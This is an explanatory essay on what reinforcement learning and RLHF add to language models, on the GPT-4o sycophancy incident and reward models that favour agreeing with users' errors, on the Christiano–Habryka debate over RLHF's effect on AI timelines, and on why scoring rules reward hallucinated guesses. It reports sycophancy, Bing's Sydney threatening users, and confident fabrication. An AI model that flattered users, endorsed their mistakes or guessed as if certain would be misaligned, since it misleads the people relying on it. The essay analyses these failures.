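The nudge accounts for less of the improvement on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested a 4-billion-parameter model on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high school students. Reinforcement learning raised the model's first-attempt accuracy from 10.0% to 19.3%. Making the base model begin its responses with "Alright", as the trained model habitually did, raised accuracy to 13.2%, which was about 35% of the gain from reinforcement learning.

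They then let the base model write the answer but substituted the trained model's choice of token wherever the two models' top choices differed. This changed about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. Using the base model's own top choices there recovered much less, and favoring answers to which the base model already gave high probability did not consistently improve results on these problems. So training had changed only a few decisions, but the base model rarely made those decisions well. The combined model also kept more variety than the trained model, and with 256 attempts it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model.

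There is also evidence of larger additions. The survey describes a study in which models learned strategies absent from the base model after long training with periodic resets. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) trained a small model toward a behavior that it initially showed only about 0.5% of the time. Training failed when the model earned rewards only for complete success, but adding rewards for partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50%.

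A supporter of the exposing view could answer that 0.5% is more than zero. Whether the base model "had" the behavior then depends on how many tries the tester allows. At that rate, the behavior would have about a 27% chance of appearing at least once in 64 independent tries, and a 99% chance in 1,000.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, argues that what training changes depends on the base model. Sometimes the model can already produce full solutions within a feasible number of tries, and training makes them more common. Sometimes it has the separate skills but can't combine them, and sometimes it lacks the skills. In Qu's experiments with three small models, models that had mastered the separate skills did not always learn to combine them through reinforcement learning.

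The RLHF results from 2022 and 2023 mostly suggest that the models could already produce good answers before RLHF. Good prompting recovered some or all of the gains, exam scores stayed flat, and the penalty kept the trained model close to its starting point. By the definitions used here, RLHF in those years increased usefulness far more than ability. The newer experiments suggest that this conclusion may not hold for all reinforcement learning, especially long runs with automatic checks.

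### How preference training can make behavior worse

RLHF can also introduce faults, such as excessive hedging. When asked about firing a cannonball at a pumpkin, GPT-3 called the pumpkin a strong magnet. InstructGPT instead wrote that nobody could accurately predict what would happen and listed the many factors involved, although Ouyang and colleagues remark that the pumpkin would probably be destroyed. They suspected that InstructGPT hedged partly because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows.

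A more serious fault is sycophancy, in which a model affirms what the user believes or feels even when the facts or good judgment suggest otherwise. On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day. The restoration took about 24 hours.

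OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that these ratings sometimes favored agreeable answers. It called this an early assessment and published no experiment isolating each change's effect.

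Before the release, the update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reactions. A trial that measures whether users like a model is a poor check on training that rewards the model for being liked. The update did well on this commercial measure because it was sycophantic, which also made it less safe. OpenAI later added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch.

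Shapira and colleagues have since measured how often reward models favor this behavior. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user's error and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

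Under the formula above, even a small advantage in score can matter. Suppose a model agrees with a mistaken user 20% of the time, and every agreeing answer scores 0.1 points higher than every correction. With β at 0.1, ideal training would raise the rate of agreement to about 40%. If corrections scored 0.1 points higher instead, the rate would fall to about 8%.

Shapira and colleagues tested this prediction by generating several answers and keeping the one that the reward model scored highest. As they generated more answers, the selected ones became more sycophantic on questions where agreement earned a higher reward, and less sycophantic on the others. Preference training can therefore make the same model more honest with some users and less honest with others. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty for agreement with false beliefs from the reward, and they calculate the smallest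 penalty that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. They did not test the penalty in a full training run, and using it would require a reliable way to detect agreement.

Preference training is only one source of sycophancy. Yao and colleagues measured sycophancy at each available stage of training in five families of openly available models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Every base model already gave weight to a claim in the prompt, and more weight if the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. But when a user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. The models with further training abandoned correct answers more often, and several did so in more than half of the cases where they had been least certain.

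This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. Later preference training reduced it in the Tülu-3 model family, but in the OLMo-2 family it grew at every stage. Both families used direct preference optimization, so the results don't show exactly what RLHF with a separate reward model would have done.

Yao and colleagues also found that greater confidence can look like resistance to sycophancy. When a wrong suggestion came before the question, the trained models changed their answers less often than the base models did. The suggestion still shifted them toward the wrong answer, but they usually kept their original answers because they had favored them by a wider margin to begin with. This confidence also made their wrong answers harder to correct. When the user made the wrong suggestion after the model had answered, the trained models adopted it in 61% to 100% of the cases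 where they had first been right.

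## Did RLHF research speed up AI, and by how much?

If RLHF mainly made models more useful, then any effect it had on the pace of AI came largely through the users and investment it attracted. In early 2023, Paul Christiano, who had helped develop RLHF, and Oliver Habryka, who leads the team behind LessWrong, tried to estimate the size of this effect. They argued about it in the comments on Christiano's *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, posted on January 25, eight weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

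One way to measure RLHF's effect on AI progress is to estimate how much later artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, would arrive if safety researchers had not developed RLHF when they did. ChatGPT's success alone isn't enough to estimate this delay, because OpenAI might have done nearly as well with another training method, or someone else might have developed RLHF soon afterward.

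### The two positions

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that cruder methods could fix many of the obvious problems. He also expected safety research in general to cause only a small part of capability progress, because few people do it and they aren't trying to speed AI up.

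Habryka found this hard to reconcile with ChatGPT. By his account, RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which had come out in 2020 without having a comparable effect. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of this effect to RLHF. He had been arguing for two years that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling language models. As he remembered it, Christiano had doubted this, reasoning that capability researchers would already have been working on RLHF if it were worth so much.

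Christiano explained ChatGPT's success differently. OpenAI had designed its earlier models for developers but trained ChatGPT to converse with ordinary users, and far more people could easily try it. Users were also seeing several years of progress at once, because most had not noticed how good GPT-3 was or how much language models had improved after it. Christiano thought that a model trained by supervised learning on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect, and that the public would have found out how capable language models were anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4.

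### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 would be between $200 billion and $500 billion. He expected about $100 billion of that to go to startups and other new organizations, and the rest to be spent inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. An extra $10 billion is 2% to 5% of the total. Christiano at first called the $10 billion unreasonable, but he accepted it once he saw how broadly Habryka was defining investment.

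Another commenter thought the total was too high, because at $50 billion each, four large companies would each be paying for about 55,000 people and their equipment. The commenter thought $50 billion for all the major companies together was more realistic. The same $10 billion would be a larger share of a smaller total, for example about 7% of $150 billion.

Christiano then guessed that a 2% to 5% rise in investment would bring AGI one or two weeks closer, or less than a week if the rise lasted only a year. If progress were strictly proportional to investment, 2% to 5% more money for a year would produce between 1 and 2.6 extra weeks of progress. His estimate of less than a week therefore assumes that additional money produces less progress than existing spending, for example because companies are competing for the same few experts. Overall, he guessed that AGI would arrive one to four weeks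 later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT, though he said he hadn't thought about it much.

Habryka expected the money that ChatGPT attracted to go more directly toward AGI than most AI investment does, so he gave it three to five times the usual weight. This raises Christiano's estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten weeks. Habryka's final estimate was eight to sixteen weeks, because he also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much more intense and expected the new investment to attract more.

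These estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, and RLHF accounts for only part of the effect. Habryka put its share at half or more. Christiano didn't give a percentage, but if supervised training would have had a very similar effect, RLHF's share must be small. The table uses 10% to illustrate his view.

| Effect of ChatGPT on the arrival of AGI | If RLHF's share is 10% | If RLHF's share is 50% |
|---|---|---|
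| Christiano: 1 to 4 weeks sooner | About 1 to 3 days | Half a week to 2 weeks |
| Habryka: 8 to 16 weeks sooner | About 6 to 11 days | 4 to 8 weeks |

Both men accepted the $10 billion figure that started the argument, so it explains none of the remaining gap. Habryka's multiplier changes the answer by a factor of three to five. RLHF's share could change it by much more, because the argument doesn't rule out a share of 1% instead of 10%. Most of the dispute therefore depends on what OpenAI could have built without RLHF.

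Christiano also estimated his own effect on AI progress in a footnote he added long after the post. He guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent during that time and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days. He called the estimate a wild guess. If it is right, he would be among the 100 people who had done most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. The estimate isn't directly comparable to the figures for ChatGPT because it covers one person and includes some work other than RLHF.

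One of Christiano's early objections was weaker than it looked. He argued that if ChatGPT deserved credit for $10 billion in investment, then so did OpenAI's founding, Google's decisions and many other causes, and the credits would add up to far more than investment really varies. This was corrected later in the thread: for independent causes, the squares of the effects have to add up, not the effects themselves. If investment typically varies by $100 billion, a hundred independent causes could each move it by $10 billion, because 100 × 10² = 100². Causes that depend on each other can also each deserve full credit for the same result, as when a company needed both of its founders.

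### How well could OpenAI have done without RLHF?

Testing RLHF's effect directly would have meant releasing two versions of ChatGPT, identical except that only one had gone through RLHF, and comparing how the public responded to each. Nobody did this, but several partial comparisons exist.

The closest comparison is between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, two models that OpenAI offered to developers in 2022. Both started from a GPT-3.5 base model. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by supervised fine-tuning on answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and text-davinci-003 by reinforcement learning with a reward model. It released text-davinci-003 only days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest improvement. A commenter who had used OpenAI's models most days for about a year noticed a large jump from GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a much less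 clear one from there to text-davinci-003. Another commenter had been unimpressed by text-davinci-002 in small Turing tests, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person, but found ChatGPT clearly better at dialogue on the day it came out.

These are a few people's impressions, and OpenAI may have changed the training data as well as the method. The comparison still weakens Habryka's premise that little besides RLHF separated ChatGPT from GPT-3, because much of the improvement came before text-davinci-003, some of it from a better base model. But OpenAI also used human ratings to train text-davinci-002, so a small gap between it and text-davinci-003 suggests that reinforcement learning added little to supervised training on highly rated answers. OpenAI may still have needed research on human feedback.

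In a 2024 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, whether anyone could have made it with OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. Schulman answered "not exactly". He didn't think a single round of training on human-written answers would have been enough, because a model struggles to imitate text that it wouldn't have produced itself. But he thought a team could have come "pretty close" without reinforcement learning by having people edit the model's answers and training it on the edited versions over several rounds, which he said looks "a bit more like RL".

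Schulman's account supports Christiano on the algorithm, although the substitute he describes takes more work than collecting good dialogues once. It still depends on people correcting the model's own output, which is close to the central idea of RLHF. RLHF research probably accounted for a small share of ChatGPT's success if the term means reinforcement learning with a reward model, and a larger share if it includes everything OpenAI learned about collecting human judgments and training on them.

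The conversational format itself seems to have mattered. Schulman told Patel that the task for earlier instruction-following models, completing a text in a helpful way, was unclear for both the model and the people labeling its answers. People already had a sense of how a helpful robot should behave in conversation, so they could label chats more consistently, and the model behaved more sensibly as a result. He thought that OpenAI's latest instruction-following model with a chat interface would have come fairly close to ChatGPT, but that it was less accurate about facts and about its own limits. In *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built* (MIT Technology Review, 2023), Schulman and Jan Leike also said that ChatGPT was easier to use than earlier models but not much more capable.

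### Bing, LIMA and the problem of bad answers

Habryka thought he had found better evidence in February 2023, when Microsoft released a chatbot in its Bing search engine. The chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened some of its users. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, guessed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. Habryka argued that, if so, Sydney was an example of what the next best method could produce, and it was "economically unviable". Users of the message board 4chan had tried to provoke ChatGPT for weeks with much less disastrous results.

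Another participant in the thread replied that Microsoft had probably just trained Sydney badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, but text-davinci-002 did not, and neither did LaMDA, a Google chatbot from early 2022, even though Google had trained LaMDA without RLHF. Sydney could also search the web, and some users were planting pages for it to find.

Two later disclosures make Sydney harder to interpret. Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 that Bing's chatbot ran on GPT-4, so it differed from ChatGPT in both its base model and its training. Schulman told Patel that OpenAI's own first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were sometimes amazing but also hallucinated and produced "pretty unhinged" answers, even though they had gone through its full instruction-following process. Sydney's behavior might therefore have come from an early GPT-4 that needed more work of any kind. Microsoft also kept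 the product available by limiting each conversation to five questions, a crude fix of the sort Christiano had in mind, though it made the chatbot less useful.

In May 2023, Zhou, Liu and colleagues published a cleaner test of supervised training in *LIMA*. They fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model from Meta on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without reinforcement learning or preference data. Human judges found its answers at least as good as text-davinci-003's in 65% of cases and at least as good as GPT-4's in 43%. Although these figures include ties, they are what Christiano would have predicted for ordinary requests.

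LIMA did less well on risky requests. The researchers gave it 30 sensitive prompts and judged 80% of its responses safe. They warned that a hostile prompt or an unlucky choice of tokens could often produce a weak answer, and that commercial models were more robust. Thirty prompts are too few to measure the failure rate precisely, but a company with millions of users could hardly accept a rate near 20%.

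Meta's own product team chose RLHF. Two months after LIMA, its researchers wrote in the Llama 2 paper that reinforcement learning "proved highly effective". Nathan Lambert, who started the RLHF team at the AI company Hugging Face, discussed this passage on the podcast Latent Space. In *Lecture 1* of his RLHF Book course, he describes supervised fine-tuning as teaching the model the question-and-answer format, and preference training as making it richer and more flexible. He considers supervised fine-tuning a necessary foundation for the best results.

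One commenter in the 2023 thread offered what they called a fairly uninformed guess that supervised training and RLHF differ modestly in the quality of their good answers, and more in how well they avoid bad ones. That would fit both LIMA and Llama 2. It would also make RLHF more commercially important than its effect on average quality suggests, because a company may hold back a chatbot over its worst answers. Shortly before ChatGPT came out, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after it generated false research, and this added to the ChatGPT team's worries, according to techyes' *Chatgpt openai history two year anniversary* (2024).

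### Would it have happened anyway?

ChatGPT drew a larger reaction than either man had expected. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023, two months after its release, and could not recall a consumer internet application that had grown faster. After seeing this, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half. Fortune's *The inside story of ChatGPT* reported that Microsoft also expanded its deal with OpenAI by up to $10 billion that January. By November 2025, OpenAI counted about 800 million weekly users.

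Both sides can explain the demand these numbers show. Habryka can say that RLHF made the product good enough to want, while Christiano can say that people wanted what language models could already do and had lacked an easy, free way to get it.

The timing of the release did depend on a few decisions at OpenAI. Forbes, quoted in Willison (2025), reported that the company's leaders shelved the chatbot in the fall of 2022 to work on more specialized products, then changed their minds in November when those failed to catch on internally. "None of us were that enamored by it," said Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder. Some of the team also wanted to wait for GPT-4, which had finished training that August, according to techyes and Patel's interview with Schulman.

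If OpenAI had waited to release ChatGPT, the public might not have been surprised until GPT-4 came out in March 2023, about 15 weeks later. Investment would then have started to rise about 15 weeks later too. AGI would have been delayed by much less, since research was continuing in the meantime. Christiano therefore preferred to ask how many dollars ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and how far, instead of treating the whole $10 billion as new.

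But if OpenAI had only held back ChatGPT, people would still have been able to use an RLHF-trained GPT-4 in March 2023. Without RLHF, OpenAI would have needed another way to make both models behave as intended, and the delay would have depended on how long that took.

Habryka doubted that others would have developed RLHF quickly. He said Anthropic was the only other capabilities-focused lab that had set up its own RLHF process, and he didn't count it because much of its staff had come from OpenAI. Someone replied in the thread that Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist who had turned to language models because of GPT-3, would have done this or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman also cared about safety and might have stayed away from RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. Schulman later confirmed to Patel that GPT-3 had changed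 his and his team's direction.

Once OpenAI had published its results, companies had plenty of reason to copy them. *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, an early reaction to the 2022 paper, said that "even purely capabilities focused folks should be interested", because a much smaller model performed as well as a larger one. RLHF's spread after 2022 is therefore easy to explain without any safety motive, but we can infer little from it about how long RLHF would have taken to invent without safety research. Nobody can observe that now, because every company that adopted RLHF later had read the work of the teams that did it first, or hired from them.

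A remark by Schulman favors Habryka's general view that much in technology depends on who has which idea when. According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, a summary of a later interview, he thinks a few people with full hindsight could have built a model at the level of GPT-3.5 in 2018 or 2019. If a lack of knowledge held AI back more than a lack of hardware did, a useful idea that arrives early can save a lot of time. Christiano tends to give more weight to fundamentals such as the quality of the underlying models.

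If someone else would soon have developed RLHF, the early safety work did little harm but may also have done little good. A commenter argued that Christiano's defense therefore implied that his work was roughly neutral at best. The reply was that the main effect of most research is to make something happen sooner or differently. On that view, developing RLHF a year earlier would give a year's head start to both the safety research and the products that build on it.

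RLHF and related methods kept contributing to AI progress after ChatGPT. In the 2024 interview, Patel noted that the then-current GPT-4 scored about 100 Elo points higher than the original, which means it would win about 64% of comparisons between the two. Schulman said most of the gain came from post-training, the training that follows the base model, and he listed better data, more data and more rounds of feedback among the causes. By then, the companies were doing this work for their own reasons. Christiano had predicted in 2023 that RLHF would become more important over time, but that it would also become more certain that people would do it regardless of safety research.

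### The overhang argument

Christiano had another reason to think the acceleration did little harm. He argued that even if avoiding RLHF had slowed AI down, it would have created an overhang, a gap between what AI systems could do and what people realized they could do. Progress would have been slower until someone closed the gap, and then investors would have rushed in all at once.

Christiano applied the same reasoning to spending. If companies start scaling up later, they begin with smaller budgets and have more room to grow quickly. He preferred that the first training run to produce AI capable of transforming society cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because a company that has spent only $1 billion can soon afford a much larger run. He also believed that most of the effective safety work will happen once researchers can study systems close to being dangerous, so a month of delay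 in 2023 is worth less than a month later on, and a sudden jump would take away some of that more valuable time. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF.

The argument depends on AI development being able to catch up after a delay. Investors can change their minds in a week, but building data centers and chip factories and training researchers takes years. If those set the pace, development could make up only part of the lost time. Even if most of the benefit of a delay were lost, some would remain. If avoiding RLHF had delayed AGI by eight weeks and faster progress later had recovered 80% of that, AGI would still have arrived about a week and a half later.

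The argument also depends on later months being more valuable for safety than earlier ones. A commenter questioned this, arguing that more advanced AI would help reckless developers as well as careful ones and would be harder to trust. Slow work that doesn't require advanced systems, such as writing laws or training new researchers, benefits from extra time whenever it comes.

The overhang argument also fits poorly with Christiano's main claim. If RLHF had little effect on how impressive AI looked or how much money it attracted, avoiding it would have created only a small overhang. The argument is strong only if RLHF had a substantial effect, as Habryka believes.

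Habryka was more worried about the number of companies involved than about the date. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the leading AI labs, and that regulation would be much harder to pass once both were committed to AI. Another commenter expected regulation to become easier, because large companies often support rules they can afford and smaller rivals can't, and because a sudden wave of AI products could make the public more willing to regulate. If Habryka is right, a slower catch-up later would not undo the harm, since a company that has reorganized itself around AI is unlikely to stop competing.

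## Why do language models state falsehoods with confidence?

Like RLHF, research on hallucination tries to remove a failure that also makes chatbots less useful. How much a fix improves a model's ability depends on what causes the false statements. If the only cause is missing knowledge, developers have to add that knowledge, but if the model is also rewarded for guessing, they can prevent some false statements without adding any.

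In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that both causes are at work: the original training makes a base model produce false statements, and the way developers test models then gives developers too little reason to remove these errors. As an example, they asked the openly available model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, but his birthday is in autumn. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI and the other at Georgia Tech. Nature published a revised version with a new experiment in April 2026.

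### Why a base model makes up facts

Some hallucinations repeat errors in the training data. But Kalai and colleagues show that a base model would make false statements even if every training document were true. Their proof compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid.

In the judging task, half the statements come from real text, which the proof assumes to be true, and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do this task. It accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above a cutoff, and rejects it otherwise. The cutoff is 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. The proof shows that:

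error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − δ

The error rate is the share of the model's output that is false, and the misclassification rate is the share of statements it misjudges. V is the number of valid statements and E is the number of false ones, so V/E is small when there are far more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between how often the model writes statements above the cutoff and how often such statements occur in real text.

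Each birthday question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio of valid to wrong answers, V/E, is 2/364, or about 0.5%. A model that misjudges 10% of birthday statements must therefore get at least 19.5% minus δ wrong when it writes its own answers.

The factor of two arises in both ways of misjudging a statement. When the model accepts a falsehood, it gives that falsehood a probability above 1/E. The falsehood has only a 1/(2E) probability of appearing in the judging task, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate as to the misclassification rate. True statements that the model rejects make up half as large a share of the judging task as of real text. A well-calibrated model writes statements below the 1/E cutoff about as often as real text contains them. Nearly all the ones it writes are false, because it gives each a tiny probability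 and falsehoods far outnumber truths.

Training tends to keep δ small. If a model wrote statements above the cutoff too often or too rarely, scaling their probabilities down or up would improve its predictions, which is what the original training rewards. This form of calibration is weaker than matching confidence to accuracy at every level, because it concerns a single cutoff.

Hallucination is avoidable despite the bound. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database and answers "I don't know" to everything else never hallucinates. But it would predict ordinary text very poorly, so δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

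### Facts that appear once

A model misjudges statements most often when no pattern separates the true ones from the false ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labeled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples would teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

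An earlier paper, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024), gives a way to estimate how often a base model will get such facts wrong. The method, which goes back to Alan Turing, estimates the chance that the next item in a series will be new as the share of items so far that have appeared exactly once. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of a particular person's birthday, then about 20% of the birthday statements in further text of the same kind should concern people whose birthdays the training data never gave. A calibrated base model writes about such people as often as real text does and can only guess their birthdays, so it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

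The facts that appear once in the training data are used only to estimate how often these errors occur. A model could memorize all of those facts and still make these errors, because the errors concern facts that were not in its training data.

The confident tone of the errors also comes from the training data. People who write about a birthday usually state the date flatly and rarely say they don't know it. A base model that imitates them will state a made-up date just as flatly.

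Kalai and colleagues extended the earlier result to cover prompts and "I don't know" responses. If s is the share of training examples that are the only one to answer their question, and N is the total number of examples, then with at least 99% probability:

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 364 in the formula is specific to birthdays. With s at 20% and a billion examples, the two middle terms are about 0.5% each, so the minimum error rate is about 19% before subtracting δ. With only a million examples, the minimum falls below 8%, so the rule of thumb holds only with a lot of data. The paper also describes a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to s, so nobody could prove a much higher minimum for calibrated models in general.

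*Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (Miao and Kearns, 2025) found in controlled simulations that hallucination rose roughly linearly with the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Giving extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the total, made the model less calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations, as the theory predicts.

The theory doesn't explain every kind of hallucination. Language models became notorious for inventing academic references, yet most papers appear many times online, in publication lists, on personal pages and in other papers' references. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no statistical reason why models must invent references, and suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause.

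A poorly suited model can also fail where a clear pattern exists. When Kalai and colleagues asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave an answer of two or three in each of ten separate trials. The model receives the word as tokens such as "EEP", not as single letters. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason at length before answering, spelled out the word and counted one. Here a gain in ability removed the false answer, so for some kinds of hallucination, reducing errors can't be separated from improving ability.

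### What the bounds assume

Some of the assumptions make the minimum error rate a cautious estimate. Real training data contains errors, and there are many ways to phrase a falsehood, so Kalai and colleagues expect real base models to make errors more often than this minimum.

Kalai and Vempala also make a more debatable assumption, that all statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that this framework has no independent definition of truth. A statement counts as a fact if it could have come from the source of the training data, and otherwise as a hallucination. They prove that, under these assumptions, a model that produces statements outside its training data will almost certainly hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. More training data alone can't prevent this as long as the model keeps producing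 new statements.

Kalai and Vempala apply their bound only to arbitrary facts, not to facts that follow from rules. For example, a model that has learned arithmetic can correctly state that 572 is less than 120,523 without having seen the comparison before. Much of science falls between these two kinds of fact.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) shows that the original assumptions make discovery almost impossible. If falsehoods vastly outnumber truths and all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, any new statement is almost certainly false. The paper adds a middle group of statements that the training data makes plausible but doesn't settle. If each of these has a 50% chance of being true, a model that proposes them will make about one discovery for every falsehood.

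They then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, varying the share of facts that appeared only once in the training data. Models trained on more such facts made more discoveries. So the property of the data that the earlier theory links to hallucination can also help a model make discoveries. A developer who stopped a model from ever going beyond its training data would prevent both the mistakes and the discoveries. Laboratory tests or computer checks can often separate the two after the model has proposed them.

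### How scoring rewards guessing

The bounds apply to base models, and developers can reduce hallucination in many ways during later training. Kalai and colleagues argue that some hallucination persists because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know".

Suppose a test gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 points on average if it guesses and zero if it abstains. Even a blind guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, so abstaining is never the best choice, however unsure the model is. Vague answers don't help either, since "sometime in autumn" gets no credit when the question requires a date.

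Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential tests, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers on a ten-point scale. Its instructions suggest three or four points for a response that doesn't help the user, but five or six for a fair one that contains hallucinations.

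Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the Nature version, compared two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test with 4,326 short factual questions:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong answers | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Right answers when told always to guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

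o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When the prompt told both models always to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate, so its lower accuracy in the ordinary test came from abstaining rather than from a lack of knowledge.

Test scores can affect a model's behavior because developers use them to choose training data and methods and to decide which model to release. Reinforcement learning can also reward guessing directly, if the checker gives one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to RLHF, where a reward model that scores long, confident answers above accurate ones will train a model to make up details. Anthropic reward models showed this fault when they scored a polished but wrong account of US elections above an admission of not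 knowing.

It is still unknown how much hallucination comes from test scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk about the 2025 paper, Vempala called the work "entirely theoretical", and OpenAI's summary says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proof shows which behavior earns the highest score, but not how strongly developers' pursuit of high scores has shaped any particular model. Labelers and users who like confident answers could produce much of the same behavior even if every public test changed its scoring.

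### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question state a confidence threshold, t. A right answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero, while a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

Since 1 − t is positive, the score is above zero only when p is greater than t. Answering therefore improves the model's expected score only when its confidence exceeds the threshold, assuming its confidence is accurate. With t at 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess with a 60% chance of being right scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points on average, so the model should abstain.

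| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea, and the SAT, an American college admissions test, once used them. Kalai and colleagues add that each question should state the penalty, and that the main tests of ability should use such penalties, not just special tests for hallucination. The right confidence threshold for answering depends on the use, since a wrong guess about an acronym matters less than one about how many people an elevator can carry. If the prompt gives the threshold, the same model can guess freely about the acronym and hold back about the elevator.

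One experiment tested how scoring affects developers' incentives, using a simple method to reduce hallucination in Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered each SimpleQA question twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. This reduced errors in all four models but also lowered their accuracy. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. When the prompt stated a one-point penalty for a wrong answer, the same method raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30.

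This kind of hallucination reduction has an alignment tax on accuracy tests because of the scoring rule. The models' scores fell only because they no longer earned points from lucky or uncertain guesses, and they retained as much knowledge as before.

Higher accuracy alone wouldn't remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and makes up answers to the other 30. If it learns 20 of those answers, it will still make up the remaining ten as long as guessing is rewarded. OpenAI notes that some questions are unanswerable for any model, however capable. It also argues that a small model can sometimes recognize its limits more easily than a large one. A model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while one with a little has to work out whether that is enough to answer. On this account, hallucination can be reduced to some extent without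 improving general capabilities.

### Do models follow the threshold?

A stated penalty gives a model a reason to abstain when it is unsure, but the model still has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026), which uses an equivalent scoring rule, makes the same point. In the Nature experiment, the four models abstained more often as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by never answering.

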